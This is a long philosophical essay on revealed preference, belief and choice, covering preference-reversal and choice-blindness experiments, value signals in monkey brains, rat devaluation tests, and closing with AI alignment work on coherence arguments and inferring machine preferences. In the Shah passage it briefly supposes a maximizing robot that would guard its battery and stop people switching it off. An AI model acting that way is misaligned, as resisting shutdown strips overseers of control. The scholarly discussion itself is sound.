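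Partial belief is harder to accommodate. In another of Schwarz's examples, someone suspects that an apple is made of wax. Whether she takes it depends on how strongly she suspects this and how much she would mind, so neither "taking an apple" nor "taking a wax apple" describes her option. The economist can treat the option as a gamble that yields an apple if it is real and a lump of wax if not, but he needs her probabilities to do so, and faces the same problem as with Clara's bets. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, extends the behavioural reading to probabilities, so Thoma could treat the rows of Clara's table as equally good summaries of Clara's choices. But then the probabilities in the model cannot also be the beliefs that the first condition requires.

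Beck objects to the second condition. He asks why a feature should go into the description just because the agent would act differently depending on whether she believed it was present. The obvious explanation is that her preferences, in the ordinary sense, are sensitive to it. Other philosophers openly use this sensitivity as their test. Roberto Fumagalli, for instance, allows an economist to add a factor to the description if the agent's preferences can be shown to track it. According to Beck, Thoma's condition selects the same features, so she still relies on information about motives.

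Thoma could reply that an economist can find out which features matter without knowing why they do. The economist can tell Tony that there will be live music at Bella Napoli and see whether he still goes. Beck is probably right that both sides would run the same tests, but Thoma can agree without accepting Beck's explanation of the results.

Hausman finds a different drawback. On Thoma's account, Vincent chose to eat at Bella Napoli when he could have eaten at Vesuvio, while Tony chose to eat there when he could not have eaten at Vesuvio. The two men therefore made different choices, but nobody could tell the choices apart by watching them eat there. Hausman also suspects that anyone who works out what Tony believes will rely on assumptions about what he wants. Even someone who asks him must assume that he would rather tell the truth than lie. Hausman concedes that Thoma can say economists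 do not need a theory of how to find out people's beliefs.

An economist who accepts limited mentalism can still define preference as a pattern of choice, and can still apply Afriat's methods once he has described the options as the agent sees them. But he has to give up the claim that choices are all the evidence he needs, which was part of revealed preference theory's appeal for those who, like Little, hoped to explain behaviour by behaviour alone. Guala concludes that bringing in beliefs defeats the behaviourist's purpose. Thoma thinks that purpose is out of date, and that the theory's main attraction is that it lets economists ignore what moves people to choose. She keeps the theory's definition of preference, but not for Samuelson's or Little's reasons. Someone who accepts beliefs cannot reject desires merely because they are unobservable, so the case for limited mentalism has to rest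 on its generality and on doubts about particular accounts of motivation.

### The last apple

To infer an agent's preferences, an economist needs to know more than the agent's choices and beliefs. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. He calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused".

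His best-known example is the polite guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but takes one when there are two. Her choices violate the weak axiom and a condition economists call α, which requires that anyone who picks an item from a large menu also picks it from any smaller menu that includes it. But her behaviour makes sense once we know that she considers it rude to take the last apple.

In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she accepts. If he had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine, she would have stayed at home. These choices also violate the weak axiom, but here the reason is that she learns something about her host from the longer menu. Sen calls this the epistemic value of a menu.

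Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain the tea case by distinguishing the items on the menu from the consequences she cares about. Suppose tea in a house without drugs is worth 10 to her, staying at home 6, and tea in a house where people take cocaine 2. If she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the house is free of drugs, accepting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so she goes. After an offer of cocaine, the expected utility of tea falls to 2, so she stays at home. Only her beliefs have changed, since she still ranks the consequences the same way. Thoma's first condition covers this case because the economist would describe the tea as she understands it.

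The polite guest learns nothing new about the first apple from seeing a second. To account for her choices, Bossert and Suzumura add, for each menu, a list of the items a norm forbids. They require only that the agent rank whatever she takes at least as high as everything the norm permits. Her two choices then no longer conflict. When one apple is left, the norm forbids taking it, so leaving it reveals nothing about how she ranks apples. When there are two, she takes one, which reveals that she ranks having an apple above having nothing.

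This repair supports Sen's main point, because the economist has to learn the norm from something other than the choices. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of prohibitions that leaves at least one item permitted on every menu. An economist who wrote the list after seeing the choices could forbid everything the agent had passed up, and then no choices would count as inconsistent.

### When two options may count as different

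The more usual way to make the guest consistent is to count taking the last apple and taking one of two as different options. Without some limit, this method makes any choices consistent. Suppose the economist adds the whole menu to the description of every option, so that Iris buys "the pear-heavy bundle at week 1 prices" and later "the apple-heavy bundle at week 2 prices". No option now appears on more than one menu, so no choice can conflict with another. The economist can write a utility function that Iris maximizes by giving 1 to every option she took and 0 to every option she passed up. But the function predicts nothing, because every option on her next menu will be new. Schwarz points out that the method of revealed preference fails for this reason when options are described very finely.

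So economists need a rule for when two options count as different. The philosopher John Broome proposed one in 1991, which Hausman quotes in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. An economist should treat two outcomes as distinct when some difference between them "makes it rational to have a preference", and otherwise as the same. It is rational to care about being rude, so taking the last apple can count as a different outcome from taking one of two. Shopping in week 1 rather than week 2 gives Iris no reason to prefer one bundle of pears to another, unless something else also differs, such as whether she has guests.

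Broome's own example is harder to judge. Maurice would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle unless staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains. The outcomes are different, and Maurice is consistent, if and only if it is rational to mind being a coward in this way.

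On Broome's rule, transitivity has no content until someone says which differences it is rational to care about. Many economists would find this unwelcome because they want a theory of rational choice that involves no judgment about what people care about. They could instead distinguish outcomes whenever the agent cares about the difference, which is close to Fumagalli's test. Maurice is then consistent if he minds being a coward, whether or not he should. But applying this rule requires information about his attitudes, and a strong revealed preference theorist has only his choices to consult.

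Read literally, Thoma's second condition is too permissive to serve as the behavioural substitute it appears to be. The other options on a menu nearly always affect what a person chooses, so the description of each option would have to include the menu, and no choices could be inconsistent. The condition needs a restriction on which features count, and it is hard to see how to state one in general terms without mentioning what the agent cares about or what it would be reasonable to care about.

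According to Schwarz, economists often stipulate that people care only about bundles of goods, and not, for instance, about what they leave for others. On this assumption, someone who takes an apple so that a friend can have the banana appears to prefer apples. A behaviourist can defend the assumption as long as its predictions are good enough for the purpose at hand. If they fail, though, he cannot tell from a list of purchases whether the buyer is inconsistent or cares about something the assumption leaves out.

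### Coffee one day, tea the next

Thoma argues against mentalism by appealing to the need for detailed descriptions. Her example is the woman who drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, before an important meeting. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, the woman is Thoma herself, and her flatmate tries to make sense of her choices.

A single ranking of coffee and tea can fit both mornings only if she is indifferent between them. But he knows she was not indifferent on either morning, because each time she would have made the same choice even if he had misplaced the drink she chose and she had to look for it. He therefore has to include the meeting in the outcomes. To cover other mornings, he would probably also have to include how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running out, whether she is in a hurry, and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker.

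Thoma argues that people do not usually have attitudes to outcomes like these. On a quiet morning she drinks coffee because she likes the taste, without comparing coffee on quiet days with tea on days with meetings. If there had been a meeting, she would have wanted to stay calm and acted on that. Even if she did prefer one detailed outcome to another, simpler attitudes, such as liking coffee better than tea or one mug better than another, would at least partly explain that preference. So a mentalist who takes the preferences in a decision model to be states of mind attributes to people states that they often lack and that explain less than the simple attitudes do. Thoma concludes that economists should treat the detailed ranking as a summary of choices, which can help them infer the simple attitudes.

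Hausman replies that Thoma gives too much weight to an idealization. No one's actual preference ranking is independent of every circumstance, but economists need only enough detail for the question they are asking. For this case, they need only distinguish drinking coffee when nerves do not matter from drinking it when they do. These are still fairly ordinary objects of preference. The model will fail if the person has a sore throat and drinks tea for that reason, but a record of that person's past choices would not have predicted this either.

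Beck questions the assumption that everyday psychology determines which states a functionalist may count as preferences. Functionalists often let a scientific theory define a state's causal role, and economic theory could do this for preferences. Everyday desires are in any case too vague to define such a role. Beck borrows an example from Clarke, who asks what causal role common sense assigns to the desire that the government should do more about climate change.

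Phillips-Brown (2021), in *What does decision theory have to do with wanting?*, gives a reason not to separate everyday psychology and decision theory completely. Both are meant to represent people's desires and beliefs and to predict what they do. If we could not account for the concepts of one in terms of the other, we would have two competing systems, which he calls "a dubious dualism". Thoma does connect the two, since she expects economists to infer everyday attitudes from patterns of choice, but she thinks only the everyday attitudes are states of mind.

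A simple example suggests that the two sides are close. Suppose that five circumstances, each present or absent, affect whether she drinks coffee or tea. They combine in 32 ways, which with two drinks makes 64 detailed outcomes, more than she could plausibly have considered. But if the circumstances affect her independently, six attitudes are enough to determine which drink she takes in every combination: one to the taste of coffee compared with tea, and one to each circumstance. A mentalist can say that she has the detailed preferences because she has the six attitudes that generate them, just as a person can know how to add two numbers she has never added before. Thoma can accept the six attitudes but deny that there is any further state for each pair of outcomes. On either view, the six attitudes produce her choices, and the detailed ranking only summarizes those attitudes.

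### What someone would choose

Behaviourists need hypothetical choices to cover preferences that nobody acts on. Hausman gives the example of King Charles, who may well have a preference about whether the United States stays in NATO. A behaviourist can identify this preference with what Charles would choose if the decision were his. But that choice would depend on his beliefs. If Charles had a blue button that kept the United States in NATO and a red one that took it out, nobody could predict which he would press without knowing what he thought the buttons did.

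The behaviourist can stipulate that Charles knows what the buttons do. This rules out Tony's mistake but can introduce another problem, because an offer may change how a person sees the options. The guest who would have enjoyed tea changed her mind when her host added cocaine to the menu. Similarly, if someone handed Charles control of American foreign policy, he might reasonably conclude that the alliance was in a worse state than he had thought. He might then choose something other than what he prefers now.

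Suppose the behaviourist avoids such cases and says only that Tony is disposed to go to Vesuvio if he believes it is open. Hausman holds that a disposition to choose that depends on a belief is already a preference in the mentalist's sense. But its dependence on a belief is not enough to show this. Some people blush when they believe someone is watching them, and the tendency to blush is not an attitude. Guala can therefore accept that preferences depend on beliefs and still deny that preferences have to be mental. Thoma, too, requires only that an agent respond consistently to what it believes or registers about its situation, so her account can include rats and pigeons.

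Tony's preference does more than a tendency to blush, because it combines with his beliefs to guide what he does. If he believes Vesuvio is open, he walks there. If he believes it is full, he phones to book a table for tomorrow, and if he believes it has moved, he looks up the new address. These actions have little in common except that each would get him a meal at Vesuvio if his beliefs were true. A functionalist would call any state that combines with beliefs in this way a desire, whatever it is made of. A behaviourist can list the same dispositions and decline to call them a state of mind. But to extend the list to a situation in which he has never seen Tony, the behaviourist must ask what Tony would believe there and which action would then get him to Vesuvio.

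## Experiments on whether people and animals rank before they choose

A mentalist holds that Tony ranked Vesuvio above Bella Napoli before he went out to eat, and that this ranking would have led him to Vesuvio if he had known it was open. Experimenters can test such claims in several ways. If a person's answers come from a single ranking, different ways of asking for it should produce the same order. If an inner ranking helps to produce the choice, some brain activity before the choice should vary with how good each option is to the agent, and altering that activity should alter the choice. An agent that acts on its rating of an outcome should also act differently once the rating changes, without first repeating the old action and learning from the result. Consistent choices alone don't show that an agent ranked the options, since the alphabetical employer's hires are perfectly consistent.

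### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Someone who prefers one bet to another should also put a higher price on it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, an expected value of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, an expected value of $3.94.

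In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose the bet they would rather play from each pair, and they chose the safe bet about half the time. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each one. Of the 173, 127 (73 per cent) gave the long shot the higher price in every pair from which they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite mismatch was rare, and 144 students never produced it. Indifference doesn't explain the result. The students rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and their average rating for a chosen safe bet was 3.10 when their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 when the prices agreed with it.

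Nobody played those bets, but in another experiment fourteen students played for real money. They chose and priced three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final round. A roulette wheel set the buyer's offer. If the offer was at least as high as a student's price, he sold the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise he played it. This gave him good reason to name an honest price, because asking more than the bet was worth to him could only lose him a sale he wanted. Six of the fourteen still reversed whenever they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes.

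Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with a student who had three times chosen a bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points over a bet with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. He finally priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. If he stands by these answers, a dealer can sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet, which he likes better, and buy that back for 400. He then has no bet and 150 points fewer. The experimenters described this kind of money pump to students who would not change their answers. Of the eleven they interviewed, six changed some answers after a little persuasion, three changed them only after hearing about the money pump, and two never did.

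Careless answers alone cannot explain the pattern. If people had one ranking and sometimes made mistakes in reporting it, mismatches should be common in both directions. In the first experiment, 42.5 per cent of the answers combined a choice of the safe bet with a higher price for the long shot, and only 3.1 per cent combined a choice of the long shot with a higher price for the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that no rates of error in choosing and pricing would fit these figures. Collins and James (2015) attribute the pattern partly to random variation and partly to the change from choosing to pricing.

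Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. Slovic reports in *The Construction of Preference* that gamblers chose the two bets in one pair about equally often, but priced the long shot higher 88 per cent of the time. Of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87 per cent still priced the long shot higher. So a gambler's choice barely helped predict which bet he would price higher.

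Economists distrusted the psychologists' method. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible objections, including that people might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They added incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and ran the sessions themselves, but the reversals remained. They wrote that this seemed to suggest that "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices".

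Later experimenters got rid of the reversals by having people trade repeatedly in markets with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders may have gradually found out what they had preferred all along, or they may have learned to make their answers match because mismatches cost them money. Their eventual consistency fits both explanations.

### Why the two answers differ

A reversal could mean that a person's preferences form a cycle, or that the person shows different preferences when pricing than when choosing. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, separated these possibilities by adding a sum of cash between the two prices. Suppose the student who priced the bets at 400 and 550 can have 500 points for certain instead of either bet.

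| What he does | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Takes the long shot over 500, and 500 over the safe bet | His choices form a cycle, since he also took the safe bet over the long shot |
| Takes 500 over both bets | He overpriced the long shot |
| Takes both bets over 500 | He underpriced the safe bet |
| Takes 500 over the long shot, and the safe bet over 500 | He did both |

Only 10 per cent of the reversals came from cycles. In the other 90 per cent, the prices people gave the bets conflicted with their choices between a bet and cash, and overpricing the long shot was by far the most common cause.

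The researchers think that people asked for a price in dollars give more weight to amounts in dollars, starting from the prize and adjusting down too little for the risk. If so, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. Slovic reports that they fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like a cinema pass or dinner for two. Reversals should also occur when there is no risk. When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74 per cent took the earlier payment, but 75 per cent put a higher price on the later one.

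These results are a problem for anyone who wants a single choice ordering. Naming a selling price is also a way of choosing, since a student who asks 550 points commits to keeping the bet if offered 549 and selling it if offered 551. An ordering based on his direct choices puts the safe bet first, while one based on his sales puts the long shot first. An economist can keep both orderings, one for each procedure, but then has to decide which applies when the student faces the same bets in an auction.

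A single stored evaluation does not explain the student's two answers any better. If he had a value in mind for each bet and consulted it both times, the answers would agree. Nothing in the experiment shows which answer reflects his real ranking, though a mentalist could still say that one does and the other is a mistake. Slovic warns that the word "overpricing" does not imply that the choice was the true preference.

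### Constructed preferences

Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them, by a method that depends on the question. He quotes a comparison between views of preference and three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, and on this view a preference is like a body temperature, which a person can misreport. The second calls them as they are, and on this view people know their preferences as they know the multiplication table. The third says that they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the third view is closest to the truth for important, complex or unfamiliar choices, such as those between jobs or surgical treatments.

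One of Slovic's examples is a choice between two road safety programmes, one of which saves more lives but costs more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67 per cent of people took the programme that saves more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and had to fill it in so that the two were equally attractive. Someone who wrote in less than $55 million, the real cost of the programme that saves more lives, would have to regard $55 million as too much and so should choose the cheaper programme. Judging by the figures people wrote in, only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saves more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people who are choosing look for a good reason, such as saving more lives, while people who fill in a number have to trade lives against money.

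A constructed preference can still be a comparative evaluation. If someone thinks about two bets for ten seconds, comes to favour the safe one and therefore takes it, she has ranked them before choosing, and the ranking helped to cause her choice. The experiments are evidence against a ranking that exists before anyone asks and stays the same however they ask. They therefore challenge Hausman's concept of preference less than the assumptions of stability and context independence that he found in economics. They fit Bradley's view well, since on that view a person has no preference between two alternatives until she has compared them. They also make hypothetical choices less useful to behaviourists, because what a person would choose may depend on how the choice is presented to her.

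### Defending a choice one did not make

If people compare options before choosing, we might expect them to know what they chose and why. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

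Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting everything they said afterwards. They explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as choices they had made. Some of their reasons mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so those reasons could not have produced the choice. Others fitted only the face they had picked, as when they mentioned a smile although the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

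The experiment suggests that people's explanations are unreliable evidence of how they ranked the options, but it does not show that they never ranked them. The experimenters changed only what happened after each participant had looked at two faces and pointed at one, and something must have led her to that choice.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, had 40 people choose twice between the same pairs of faces. When there had been no swap, they picked the same face again 93.3 per cent of the time, as they should if they had a fairly stable ranking. After a swap, the figure was 56.6 per cent, and it was 43.8 per cent for swaps they had not noticed. They then rated every face separately on a ten-point scale. On average, they rated the face they had first chosen 1.2 points above the other when there had been no swap, but only 0.2 points above it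 after a swap.

This result is hard to describe in terms of choices alone. In both conditions, people had chosen the face they found more attractive, but the conditions differed in which face people later believed they had chosen. A mentalist can say that this belief changed their evaluation of the faces, which then affected both the second choice and the ratings. On this account, evaluations help cause choices but are also shaped partly by what people believe about their choices.

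Recent work casts doubt on how blind the participants were. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version in which 41 people judged which of two colour photographs others had rated more beautiful. The computer swapped 8 of each person's choices. Participants mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time, but when the researchers later told them about the trick, they identified 84 per cent and wrongly picked out very few unswapped choices. Their pupils also widened more after a swap than after an ordinary trial, even when they didn't mention the swap. The ten people who never mentioned a swap during the experiment later identified 6.7 of the 8 on average, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

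The evidence was weaker for black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original photographs. Another 23 people later identified only 43 per cent of those swaps, though their pupils again widened whether or not they had reported the swap. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in three experiments that people report more swaps when the experimenter seems less reliable. So some participants who seem not to notice a swap are probably being polite, or trusting the experimenter over their own memory. Keeping quiet about a noticed swap is less likely to explain the changed choices in the 2013 study, because participants who showed that they had noticed one went back to their original face 82.5 per cent of the time.

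### Value signals in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for evaluations more directly, in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single neurons there while monkeys chose between juices in varying amounts. If a monkey were equally likely to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, the researchers would count the two amounts as equal in value. They found some cells whose firing depended on the value of one of the juices on offer, whichever juice the monkey then took. Other cells fired according to which juice it chose. A third group fired according to the value of what it chose, so these cells would fire about equally for one drop of grape and three of apple.

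*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* explains that researchers infer the values in such studies from the animals' choices and then use those values to interpret the neurons' activity. A behaviourist could therefore say that the researchers have found brain activity matching a choice ordering. The match does not show that the activity helps to cause the choice, since a cell might fire more for better juice merely because the monkey pays more attention to that juice.

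In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues tested whether the orbitofrontal cortex plays a causal role in choice by passing electric currents through it while monkeys chose between juices. A weak current raised the value the monkeys placed on the juices and shifted their choices in the direction the researchers had predicted. A stronger current disrupted the valuation and made choices more variable.

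The prediction depended on these cells adjusting to the range of values on offer, as described in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*. Suppose a cell can add at most 20 spikes a second. If offers run from 0 to 4 units of value, each unit adds 5 spikes, but if they run from 0 to 10, each unit adds only 2. Ten extra spikes then represent 2 units in the first case and 5 in the second. A current that excites the cells for both juices should therefore favour the juice with the wider range of values, and Ballesta and colleagues found that it did.

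This result supports functionalists because it comes close to meeting Clarke's condition that some intervention could change the value of a genuine inner variable. Other experiments also support them. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison between two offers without altering the value of either. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) switched off a similar area in mice, whose choices between juices then became more variable, while the relative value of the juices changed erratically. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) found many cells that encode the difference in value between two options once the monkey has seen both, which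 is much what one would expect of a comparative evaluation in the brain.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not, by default, score options on a common scale and use the scores to choose. They point out that brain activity can vary with value in a particular task without its function being to represent value. Psychologists can also explain many choices with simple rules that need no overall score, such as taking the option that is better in the most important respect. And an animal can learn a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, by repeating what has worked before, so it could choose well without working out what each option is worth.

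The stimulation experiments are hard to explain on this view, at least for monkeys choosing juice, because the researchers used the idea of a value scale to predict which way the choices would shift. But those monkeys had long practice at a task in which only the kind and amount of juice varied, and a common scale would be most useful in that kind of task. The results are little evidence of whether a person has a common scale for jobs or surgical treatments, and preference reversals suggest that people often don't. A comparative evaluation doesn't need a common scale either. Lena could prefer one flat to another by comparing their rent and then their size, without giving either flat a score.

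### Food that has become unpleasant

Animal psychologists use the outcome devaluation test, which needs no electrodes, to tell a learned habit from an action that depends on the value of its outcome. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then takes away the lever, lets the rat eat some pellets and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill. After a few repetitions, the rat avoids the pellets. The experimenter then puts the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces anything.

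Withholding the pellets is essential, because a rat that got unpleasant food for pressing could learn from that to stop. Without that experience, it can respond to the change only by combining its earlier knowledge that pressing brings pellets with its new dislike of them. If training has only built a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever, it should press as often as a rat that still likes the pellets.

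Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran such a test in 1981. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned food and others ill after they ate the free food, so that each group became averse to one kind. The rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill, so a general effect of illness could not explain the difference.

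In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets before the devaluation pressed the lever less than rats that still liked the pellets, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as those that still liked them. The highly trained rats had also come to dislike the food, but this no longer affected how much they pressed.

Before the pellets became unpleasant, no one could have told from a rat's lever presses whether it was acting on the value of the food or out of habit. The test results are also behaviour, so a behaviourist can add them to the record, but the experimenters ran the test because they had a hypothesis about what produced the pressing. The same kind of test could distinguish two of Tony's refusals of pepperoni pizza in Guala's example. If Tony learned that the pizza had not caused his illness, he should reconsider if he was refusing because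 he remembered being ill, but not if he was refusing out of habit.

A rat that stops pressing a lever for bad food shows only that it acts on the value of one outcome. In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla came closer to testing a comparison by training rats to earn two foods, each with a different action. When they devalued one food, the rats did less of the action that had earned it and kept up the other. This is good evidence that rats act on their evaluations of particular outcomes, though they could do so without a complete ranking or a common scale.

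The test works only partly in people. It detects actions that depend on an outcome's value, since people who have eaten their fill of one food usually work less for it and more for another, but habits have been harder to produce. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had practised pressing buttons for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack they no longer wanted, whereas people with one day's practice cut back. But in five experiments published in 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues failed to make people less sensitive to devaluation by training them longer. A preregistered study from four laboratories, published by Eva Pool and colleagues in 2022, also found no overall effect of the amount of training.

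These failures may mean that a few days of button-pressing is too little to build a strong habit, or that people who have time to think can override one. A 2019 experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues supports the second explanation. They had people practise pressing particular keys for particular symbols over several days and then changed some of the pairings. When people had to respond almost at once, they often pressed the old key, but with slightly more time they pressed the correct one.

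## Whether a utility function gives a machine preferences

Finding out whether an animal rates its options before it acts takes experiments. It should be easier with a machine, since an engineer can often read its program. But people who say that a machine has a utility function may mean any of three things. An observer may have fitted the function to the machine's behaviour, as Afriat's method fits one to a list of purchases. The designer may have had the function in mind, like an engineer who builds a thermostat to keep rooms at 20 degrees. Or the machine may compute the function and use the results to choose what it does, as a chess program does when it scores positions. Only the third meaning implies that something inside the machine corresponds to the function.

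### A function for every policy

Some lists of purchases, such as Iris's, fit no utility function, so learning that a shopper's list fits one is informative. Learning that a machine's behavior fits one is uninformative if utility can depend on the machine's whole history, meaning everything it observes and does from start to finish.

A deterministic policy always selects the same action after the same events. For any such policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history in which each action is the one the policy selects at that point, and 0 to every other history. A machine that follows the policy always scores 1, whatever its surroundings do. No history scores higher, so any machine that follows a deterministic policy maximizes expected utility for some utility function.

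The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a similar construction that awards one point at each step for taking the policy's action. That version works only if runs have a fixed length. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch at every step, and its battery lasts 10 steps, or 100 if it spends one of them plugging itself in. Twitching throughout earns 10 points, but plugging in once and twitching the rest of the time earns 99. Scoring whole histories avoids this, because a single departure from the policy reduces the score to 0.

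The twitching robot is Shah's example. It maximizes its fitted score, but it is not trying to twitch as much as possible. A machine with that aim would guard its battery and stop people from switching it off. If someone switches this robot off halfway, everything it has done is still what its policy would have selected, so it still scores 1. The function also doesn't help an observer predict anything new, since the observer has to know the whole policy before writing the function down.

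Shah considers whether this leaves von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without content. Most of their axioms concern gambles. An observer who knows exactly what each action will lead to, and sees only which history the machine brings about, cannot test those axioms. Only transitivity remains, and the observer can always satisfy it by ranking the actual history first.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, goes further and points out that every object in the universe maximizes a function that gives 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others. The reply then argues that the important question is whether modelling something as a maximizer is useful, since anything usefully modelled that way will at least seem goal-directed to whoever is modelling it. Modelling the robot that way isn't useful, because "it twitches" is a shorter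 description and predicts just as much.

### Limits on what utility can depend on

Fitting a function is informative again if the observer may not use the whole history. The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* lets value depend only on the final state of the world. Suppose the twitching robot has wheels it never uses and is in a house where it could reach any of three rooms at any step. If it starts in the kitchen, it ends there when it could have ended in the study, so the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the study. If it starts in the study, the reverse must hold. The same goes for every pair of rooms, so the robot maximizes value only if all three rooms are worth the same, and in that case every policy is optimal. The post proves that a policy maximizes value only when all final states are worth the same exactly if its choices place every final state at least as high as every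 other.

This restriction needs its own defence, because expected utility theory doesn't require an agent to care only about how things end. Marta cared about keeping her promise, and whether she kept it depends on what she had told her brother as well as on where his sofa ended up. So anyone who predicts that a capable machine will steer the world towards certain outcomes needs a separate reason to think it ranks only outcomes. Designers may provide one, since they usually want machines for their results and will discard those that go round in circles. But then the prediction depends on what designers select for, and the theorem adds little.

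Money-pump arguments also depend on an assumption about what matters to the agent. Suppose a trading program's preferences form a cycle like the stamp collector's, and a dealer offers to swap its C for B, then B for A, then A for C, for a penny each time. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out such an argument, warns that the simple version has a serious flaw, and turns to the theory of choices made in sequence.

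The program can avoid being exploited if it looks ahead. Suppose it knows that the three offers will come in that order and will stop as soon as it refuses one. It also knows that if it ever holds A, it will pay to swap A for C. At the second offer, its choice is therefore between keeping B and ending up with C, and since it prefers B to C, it refuses. Knowing this, it accepts the first offer and pays one penny for B. Its preferences still form a cycle, but it has paid for something it prefers to what it had.

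Even a program that pays all three pence has lost something only if it ranks having money above not having it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out more generally that coherence arguments concern creatures that already have preferences, which their own choices could thwart. Such an agent has a reason to remove its inconsistencies. But its coherence depends on how its behaviour fits its own preferences and beliefs, so AI Impacts holds that finding some function its behaviour maximizes does not show that it is coherent.

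### One set of moves, three planners

An observer who knows that a machine ranks outcomes can infer the ranking from its behaviour only if he also knows how the machine turns the ranking into action. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term "planner" for what turns a reward function, which in their usage scores each action in each situation, into a policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

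The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the given policy, so it fits every reward function. For example, if a machine can choose among moves a, b and c and selects a, a planner that always selects a fits any reward function over the three moves. Other pairs of planner and reward function also fit.

| Planner | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Move selected |
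|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (takes the highest score) | 5 | 2 | −1 | a |
| Anti-rational (takes the lowest score) | −5 | −2 | 1 | a |
| Indifferent (takes a whatever the scores) | 0 | 0 | 0 | a |

Watching the machine for longer does not help, because an observer can fill in a table like this for every situation the machine could face. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy. The difficulty resembles the one with Clara's bets, where any probability of rain fitted her choices if the values of the prizes changed to match. But here even the direction of the ranking is undetermined, and a helper who guessed wrong might work hard to bring about whatever the agent most wanted to avoid.

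When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate a planner and its reward function, and find that this does not settle which pair to choose. The anti-rational pair is the rational pair with two minus signs added, so its program is barely longer. The indifferent pair is close to the simplest possible, because every pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and this one contains little else.

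For a human, the pair that most people would accept as true is probably longer, because it has to specify where the person goes wrong and by how much. For instance, it has to account for why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments for this claim and call it a conjecture. Their formal results also depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which that pair had a very short name.

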